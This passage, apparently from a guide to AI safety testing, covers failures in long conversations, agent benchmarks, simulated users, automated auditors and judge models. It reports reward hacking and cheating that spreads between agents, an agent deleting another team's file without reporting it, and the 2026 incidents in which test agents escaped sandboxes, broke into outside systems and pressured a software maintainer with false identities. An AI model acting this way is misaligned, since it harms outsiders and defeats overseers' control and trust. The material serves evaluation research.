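Developers see longer conversations than most benchmarks cover. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged that the product's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. The admission is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from it, but the company published no failure rates by conversation length.

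Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations. OpenAI had picked scenarios that were likely to cause failures and cautioned that error rates in its tests do not represent average use, so the estimate does not show that 5% of ordinary long conversations go wrong.

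In the system card released with GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its pre-release tests in this area as typically very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from past models. Replaying this history tests whether a new model can recover from an older model's mistakes, but not whether it would make similar mistakes itself. OpenAI has also announced methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which could test the latter.

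OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains in single long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm and by 16% where it was harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10%.

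The same announcement says that risk can also arise across separate conversations, when a user shows signs of harmful intent in one chat and makes a related, innocent-looking request in another. In rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI now gives the model short notes on earlier safety-relevant chats. A test that starts every conversation with an empty history would miss this kind of risk, however many turns each conversation has.

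### Unsafe replies and unsafe conversations

Multi-turn results can report the share of replies that are unsafe or the share of conversations that contain at least one unsafe reply. These can be very different numbers. If each reply has the same probability *p* of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At 1% per reply, 50 replies give

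$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The model in this example is just as safe at the 50th reply as at the first, but a longer conversation gives it more opportunities to fail.

Real failures are rarely independent. If 1% of replies are unsafe and each conversation has 50 replies, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if every reply in the affected conversations is unsafe, and 50% if no conversation has more than one unsafe reply. Testers therefore need to know how failures cluster, as well as the rate per reply, to work out how many conversations go wrong.

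The formula also helps interpret the rise from 9.8% to 28.1% that Liao and colleagues found. If every reply had carried an independent 9.8% risk, 51% of seven-exchange conversations would have been unsafe, well above the actual 28.1%. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that the models became less safe as conversations continued. Among conversations that had been safe until then, the failure rate fell from roughly 6% at each of the second and third replies to 3% at each of the sixth and seventh. One likely reason is that the conversations that were easiest to derail had already failed, leaving those that the models handled well.

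Salmani and Lewis report the unsafe rate at each position. This is better evidence of a decline in safety, although each rate combines new failures with old ones that continue. Each rate is also a minimum for the share of conversations that contain an unsafe reply. For example, 85% of Gemma's final replies to the medical user were unsafe, so at least 85% of those long conversations contained an unsafe reply.

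Some scoring rules are sensitive to conversation length. Cao and colleagues score each conversation by its worst reply. This is sensible when a single dangerous answer is enough to cause harm, but a ten-turn conversation has more chances of a low score than a three-turn one, so testers should compare such scores only between conversations of equal length.

The unit also matters when estimating how many users are affected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Reading the message figure as a share of users would understate the number of people affected by a factor of seven.

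| Claim | Measure it needs |
|---|---|
| The model becomes less safe as a conversation continues | Unsafe rate at each reply position, with the same mix of conversations at every position |
| Length itself causes the decline | The same request after short and long harmless conversations |
| A persistent user will eventually succeed | Share of conversations that have failed by the *n*th attempt |
| The model recovers after a mistake | Unsafe rate among the replies that follow an unsafe one |
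| A certain share of users' conversations will contain harm | Share with at least one unsafe reply, at the lengths and with the requests that users produce |
| Reviewers will face a certain number of harmful replies a day | Unsafe rate per reply in actual use, multiplied by daily replies |

A tester who scores every reply and records their order can calculate several of these measures from the same conversations, whereas a tester who gives one verdict per conversation can calculate only a few. The forecasts in the last two rows also require data on real use. If most of a product's conversations are short, long ones may contribute little to its total harm, and OpenAI found that simulating further turns added little to its forecasts of a new model's behaviour. A forecast from short conversations would be much harder to defend for a companion app whose users talk to the same character for months.

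## Fixed tasks and tools in tests of agents

An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free space in a store of software files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

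Testing an agent requires fixing more conditions than testing a chatbot. The agent's tools determine which actions are possible, and its accounts determine whose property those actions affect. Files carry the results of one step into the next, so a mistake at the third step changes what the agent finds at the tenth. Other agents may be working on the same files, and an agent that serves customers needs a simulated user or a real person to play the customer. After the run, testers can reverse some consequences, such as a file deleted from a simulated store, but not others, such as an email that a stranger has read.

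### From questions to live systems

| Type of test | What the agent's actions affect | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an action | Nothing | One reply per case | Whether the model would think of the action, or carry it out |
| Imitated tools | A story that a second model makes up as the test goes on | Extra model calls at every step | Anything the second model gets wrong |
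| Sealed environment | Real files and programs on an isolated computer | Building, resetting and securing each environment | People, websites and services that the designers did not build |
| Live systems | Real accounts, networks and people | Close supervision, and possible harm to outsiders | Rare failures, because testers can afford few runs |

### Asking what a model would do

In *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a model plays a manager and picks one of two options. In one example, the goal is to maximise a farm's crop yield. One option achieves the goal but causes small injuries to the workers, and the other spares the workers but misses the goal. The model answers with a letter, which software reads, so each case takes one short reply and needs no judge model.

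The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios of this kind and 1,012 control scenarios, in which the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The control scenarios catch models that reject any option that mentions damage. If *H* is the share of cases in which a model avoids harming people, and *C* the share in which it accepts damage to objects, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

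$$\text{score} = \frac{2HC}{H + C}$$

The table shows five of the models, all since overtaken by newer ones.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7 |

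Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first, although it chose to harm people or gave no clear answer in 44% of the cases. The formula gives the same weight to sparing a chair as to injuring a worker. The separate columns are more useful to a company that puts preventing injuries ahead of protecting furniture.

The 25 people who rated the scenarios gave those with human victims an average of 4.0 out of 5 for realism. This rating measures face validity, but other features of the design are less realistic. The scenarios spell out the harmful option, whereas a real agent would have to think of it. They offer only two options, and a model that declines to choose gets no credit, although a good manager might stop and ask someone. They also press the model towards harm, for example with statements that competitors already do the harmful thing or that missing the goal may lead to the system's termination. Some of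 these features raise the score and others lower it, and nobody can tell from the benchmark alone which effect is larger.

When Simhi and colleagues asked the models directly which option was harmful, the models' answers matched human judgements. The models could therefore identify the harmful option, but they often chose it anyway. Adding a sentence that stressed the importance of the goal lowered some models' safety scores by ten points or more. Even a model that picks the safe option on a multiple-choice question may act differently when it has tools, as with the models that advised against an elephant trek and then booked it.

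### Imitated tools

A tester can have a second language model write the result of every tool call an agent makes. When the agent asks for a list of files, for instance, the second model invents a plausible one. The tester doesn't have to build a file system, and the agent can attempt something catastrophic without affecting any real system.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment with this method. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments in which models had cheated, or could have. It then put the model in scenarios that drew partly on real security incidents from the summer of 2026, with a language model simulating every tool. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. In the same cybersecurity scenarios, neither the model as it was before this training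 nor any of the several public Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree.

This is good evidence that the training caused the difference, because all the models faced the same scenarios. It is weaker evidence of what a model could achieve on a real network, because the second model determines whether each attack works. The second model may also leave out a file that it invented ten steps earlier, and the inconsistency could reveal to the agent that it is in a test. Anthropic ran this as a one-off experiment on its own models, so the results can't be used to compare companies, as those of a standing benchmark could.

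### Sealed environments and Gray Swan's ranking

In a sealed environment, the agent's commands really run, and the tester can inspect what they did. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) give each agent a fresh workspace for a machine-learning task and log the files it opens and changes. The log shows whether the agent improved its score by tampering with the scoring program or using off-limits data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in an existing set of programming and command-line tasks, so that software can spot cheating without a person or a judge model reading the record. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) joins tasks into chains to approximate longer jobs.

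All three measure reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. So does the benchmark in Gray Swan's tracker that gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. A model's score is its average cheating rate over the scenarios. These are nine of the 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
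|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but the order of adjacent models is much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its upper end almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score, which is also uncertain.

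The average also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. If Gray Swan replaced that one scenario, the first model's score could fall to zero.

Like the simulated hospital inbox, the scenarios probably offer more opportunities to misbehave than ordinary work does, so the 0.8% rate does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on one real task in 125. A company whose own tasks are full of such opportunities might see a higher rate. The ranking is a sensible first filter for a buyer who worries about cheating, who would then need to test the remaining candidates on the company's own tasks. It is a poor guide to other hazards. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection,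 in which material the agent reads contains hostile instructions. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers.

User complaints give a rough idea of what else goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post complaints are not a representative sample of users. Cheating is probably underrepresented, because users don't report cheating they haven't noticed. Even so, the destructive actions are a reason to test for more than cheating, as Gray Swan's scenario with the deleted file does.

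### Agents that see each other's work

Researchers have mostly studied cheating by testing one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see what their teammates did.

Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible, and forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent counted as cheating if it did either to pass the faulty test. Each agent worked in its own copy of the task and had five tools, including one for reading files and one for running the tests.

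When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The wording of the team instructions caused the increase. One sentence told agents that the system would accept their code if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Chatbot scores similarly depend on the wording of the system prompt.

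In later rounds the agents could open a record of their teammates' code, each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. On its own this comparison could mislead, because a problem on which cheating is easy would produce both more accepted cheats and more cheating. In other experiments Vaid therefore planted the record and varied only what was in it:

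| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, perhaps partly because they could learn a method from the record. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

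A test in which each agent works with an empty record cannot reveal any of this. This is easy to fix without a live team. Vaid's planted record is a file in the agent's folder, and a benchmark designer could add such a file to an existing task and still run only one agent.

The results may not extend to other models and tasks. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of developers may depend on the set-up.

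The choice of problem affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. The tests used networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A benchmark containing only one of these problems would have shown cheating either spreading substantially or not spreading at all.

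Because every task was impossible to complete honestly, the experiments are a stress test and do not measure how often cheating spreads in real teams. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which nobody planted the first cheat. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the checking program. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, and other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

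### The 2026 incidents

Sealed tests rest on the assumption that an agent's actions stay inside them. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents' actions during tests had reached real systems.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters its products use, to estimate the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

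Impossible tasks seem to have contributed, as in Vaid's experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The messages influenced other agents' behavior, though nobody knows how strongly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted records avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which agents see a cheat.

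OpenAI withdrew the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to deploy, and began isolating its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500) had reached the real systems of three outside organisations. The exercises asked Claude to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Claude was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but an outside partner's environment had been left connected by mistake. The failure therefore began as a configuration error, and the agents had no barrier to break through.

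The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system belonged to a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but returned to the view that everything was simulated. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Believing that it was all an exercise seems to have made harmful actions more likely here, whereas chatbots often become more cautious when they suspect a test.

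The third case involved live systems from the start. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

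Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier agents had left online. In a sealed environment, the tester would have wiped these between runs.

### Realism against containment

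None of these tests was realistic in every respect. The institute's agents could reach the real internet, but they attacked a simulated network and ran without the filters that protect ordinary users. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The rates from the summer therefore poorly predict how the products behave, although the intrusions into outside organisations were real.

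Tests of agents with fixed tasks and tools may be better forecasts of what happens inside AI companies. Developers run powerful models with reduced safeguards in their daily work, and the people those models can reach have not agreed to take part. Hobbhahn wrote in an X post quoted by Axios that release to the public is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". On this view, a test environment is one of the places where the system is in use, and it needs safety checks like any other.

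Live testing can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and a sealed test would have shown it only if the designers had included people to manipulate. Sealing the environment does not guarantee safety either, as OpenAI discovered. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders.

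Testers have since moved towards containment. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, which used to be its default in cyber tests. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules. Under these rules, test environments have no internet access by default, and testers must confirm this before each evaluation. Prompts must state what is off limits as an instruction, not as a claim about the environment. Tasks must be solvable, and a monitor must end any run that goes out of bounds.

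These rules are reasonable, but they hold constant some conditions that vary in real use. Customers seldom list everything an agent must not touch, and they sometimes ask for things that cannot be done. If impossible tasks drive agents to break rules, a test with only solvable tasks will tend to understate how often agents break them. The effect may be modest, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Testers could still study impossible tasks separately, in a sealed environment with little of value inside, as Vaid did.

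Testers who end a run at the first forbidden step also can't see how far the agent would have gone. They could continue the run from its recorded state with simulated tools, much as testers can rebuild a coding agent's tools from records of real work. This would be less realistic than continuing on the live network, but the agent could no longer reach anyone outside the test.

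## Simulated users and automated testers

Simulated users let testers run back-and-forth conversations without the cost of recruiting people, but the test is only as realistic as the imitation of a person by the model playing the user.

### How a simulated conversation works

Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, describe a benchmark of mental-health support that they built with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient, the model under test plays the clinician, and a third model is the judge. A test runs as follows:

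1. A program picks the patient's age, personality, symptoms and reason for seeking help from lists of options, and a language model turns them into a four-paragraph life story.
2. The patient model reads this profile, with instructions on staying in character and writing like a person, and opens with "Hello."
3. The tested model replies. The patient model reads the reply and writes the next message, and the two continue until they have exchanged 20 messages.
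4. The judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 6 on five criteria, such as clinical accuracy and professional conduct.

Every model is tested on the same 50 simulated patients. When people played the patient, a conversation of similar length took about 20 minutes, so testing one model on all 50 would take a person nearly 17 hours. None of the 12 models reached an average score of 4 out of 6, and their scores fell when the conversations grew from 20 messages to 40.

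A simulated user can respond to the tested model's replies, so the tester doesn't have to set the length of the conversation or the wording of the user's later messages in advance. But the tester still has to choose the model that plays the user, its instructions, the set of profiles and the rule for ending the conversation. All 50 MindEval patients are Claude Haiku 4.5 with different profiles, so any tendency of that model can appear in every conversation. Hammond's criticism of the experiment in which 118 subjects rated the same person also applies here.

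Testers can check how much the simulator affects the results by changing it. When Pombal and colleagues used GPT-5 to simulate the patient, 86% of the 66 pairs among the twelve tested models kept their order in the ranking, and nine pairs switched. The scores shifted more than the ranking did.

### How simulated users differ from people

In MindEval, psychologists found that the model playing the patient often turned a profile into a caricature. For example, a 60-year-old lawyer with a traumatic old case sounded excessively ominous and pensive. Stricter instructions about style made the patients too similar, with some always writing a single sentence. The patients also confided readily and accepted every suggestion, so the benchmark barely tests how a model treats someone who resists its advice.

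MindEval also excludes patients who are about to harm themselves or others. In early trials, the models playing patient and clinician either responded safely every time or refused to continue, so the scores hardly varied. This is a serious gap for safety testing because the simulator's safety training can keep the most dangerous conversations out of the test.

Simulated users are also unusually polite. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,856 simulated conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and courses with 2,124 conversations held by 146 people. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for the people. They also wrote much longer messages, averaging 178 tokens compared with 37.

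People ran into more false statements by the assistant than simulated users did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people's more specific requests, such as for a weather forecast or a link to a course, which the assistant often lacked the information to answer. However, the people talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. The people also flagged errors in their own conversations, whereas outside annotators checked the simulated ones. The users' behaviour may therefore explain only part of the difference.

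### Two comparisons on tau-bench

Tau-bench tests customer-service agents for an invented shop and an invented airline. The customer has instructions, such as returning one item and exchanging another, and the agent has tools for looking up and changing orders. A run succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has given the customer all the required information. The standard version uses a simulated customer, which researchers can replace with a person without changing anything else.

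In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of nearly 9 points does not reflect a difference in the agent. It may not be entirely due to conversational style either, since the newer model could have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

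They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play both roles five times and sorted the tasks into six levels, from those that never succeeded to those that always did. They took three tasks from each level. Their calibration error measures how far success with people differs from success with simulated users:

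$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here *s* is the agent's success rate at difficulty level *i*, and *w* is the share of human attempts at that level. The error is zero if the simulated users predict the result with people at every level. For the American participants, it was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

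The overall averages were closer, at 50% for the six simulated rates (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%) and 45.2% for the American participants. Overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others. A company could have used the simulation to get a reasonable estimate of the average, but if it had used it to find the agent's weakest tasks, it would often have picked the wrong ones.

Some of the 15.1 points are probably due to chance. A task that fails in all five runs might succeed in some of the next five, even with the same simulated customer. The formula counts this random variation as a difference between simulated users and people. This variation does not explain the differences between groups of participants, because every group's results were compared with the same simulated rates.

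| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| US, speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A benchmark with one simulated customer would have missed the difference between dialects, just as an English-only test misses differences between languages.

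Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and about 24% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. Real customers also misunderstand things, but these participants were acting out written instructions and may have made some mistakes that nobody would make with their own order.

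The second comparison was larger. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 retail and airline tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. They rated each simulator's likeness to people from 0 to 100 by averaging six scores:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

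The four *D* scores compare style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. ECE is a calibration error like the one above, written as a fraction. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained to imitate users or sound human scored lower, from 46.9 to 67.2.

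The simulators differed from people more in style than in results. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 for style, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. The calibration error was 0.119 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.096 for GPT-4o, not far above the 0.081 between groups of people, which is roughly the error to expect from chance and ordinary variation between people.

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because simulated customers give all the details at once and stay patient when the agent makes mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of messages from people.

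Better instructions do not reliably make simulated users more like real ones. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to match what they had learned about people, and on 50 tasks its likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some of its habits became more human and others less so. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower change. Telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced calibration error for some of the groups the simulation had matched worst.

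### Applying these results to safety

Both tau-bench studies measured task success, so applying their results to safety is an inference. A medical experiment that compared people with simulated users comes closer to measuring harm. A customer who is patient and forthcoming probably makes an agent look more competent, but could either raise or lower its safety score.

A simulated user who accepts the first refusal will not reveal that a model gives in to anger or pleading. One who describes a crisis fully in the first message makes it easier to recognise than a real person who only hints at it. In both cases the model would look safer than it is. But a simulator instructed to pursue a forbidden request, as in the conversations of 51 replies, can produce failures that few real users would encounter.

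### Automated testers

Some tools also leave the design of the scenario to a language model. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025, arguing that there were now more behaviours to check than researchers could test by hand. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then writes the tested model's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

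In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran each of the 181 seed instructions with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, to avoid relying on one simulator or judge. This gave 1,086 sets of scores per tested model. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

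In the same release, Anthropic tried to make the tests harder to recognise by rewriting many seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. These changes cut spoken evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, but several models also took fewer unrequested drastic actions. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the opportunities for such actions now came later, among mundane details, and some models overlooked them. A more realistic test may therefore find fewer failures per run, even if the model is no safer.

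Anthropic has used Petri, now in its third version, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri over to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that outsiders will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, so the auditor no longer has to invent the system prompt and tools.

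Real materials make an audit more convincing, but they may not change its result. Anthropic describes an experiment that gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code for tests of reward hacking. When a model had to choose which of two transcripts was real, it picked the audit over a genuine one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The artificial details may never have affected this behaviour, or the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

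Petri explores many behaviours, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, and any examples, and works out what to look for.
2. It invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour.
3. It plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
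4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues took only a few days to produce benchmarks for four behaviours, including sabotage and sycophancy towards deluded users, and ran them on 16 models. Bloom is now available as *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' extension of Petri.

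To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten odd traits, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine traits. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong tendencies, but weaker evidence that it can detect slight ones, because a model instructed to flatter people is an easy case.

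The measured rates also depend on which model runs the test. For a trait called "increasing pep", the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points out of 10 when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves when judging, the ranking changed considerably with the amount of reasoning the tester was allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every set-up, so its first place is more trustworthy than the order of the other three.

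Bloom's scenarios are attempts to provoke the behaviour being tested, and the tester keeps trying within each conversation, so the rate Bloom reports is not a forecast of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no known true rate to compare it with.

### How reliable the judge is

These tests all rely on a judge model, which is usually validated by comparing its verdicts with people's. To validate Bloom's judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The scores agreed this well partly because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

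Human raters also disagree with one another. In MindEval, four psychologists rated three models' conversations with the same patients. Pairs of psychologists agreed on which of two models had done better 53% to 76% of the time. The judge model agreed with individual psychologists about as often, 56% to 77% of the time. But where two experts agree little more often than chance, the judge's agreement with them does not show that its ratings are correct. Some judge models also favour their own conversations. As a judge, GPT-5 ranked its own conversations about 1.6 places higher on average than the usual judge had, although Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own slightly lower.

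The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* used a judge model on a much larger scale. The judge scored 48,540 simulated conversations, six with each of ten models for each of 809 measures. The majority verdict of experts matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.667.

Whether 83.3% is good enough depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose that the experts are right and the judge errs in one case in six, equally often on harmful and harmless replies. By the earlier formula for judge errors, a true rate *p* then appears as

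$$m = \tfrac{5}{6}\,p + \tfrac{1}{6}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,p$$

A model that is harmful 1% of the time would score 17.3%, and one that is harmful 2% of the time would score 18.0%, so the judge's scores would barely differ even though the second model is harmful twice as often. The benchmark's behaviours are mostly common, since models avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1% of evaluations. The best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on this measure, and judge errors of this size would not create that gap if they affected all models equally.

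Judges also react to irrelevant details in their instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of agents' actions and a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three human annotators confirmed that each rewording was equivalent. Because a judge may change its mind even when nothing changes, the researchers subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they repeated the same prompt:

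$$\Delta = P(\text{change after rewording}) - P(\text{change on repetition})$$

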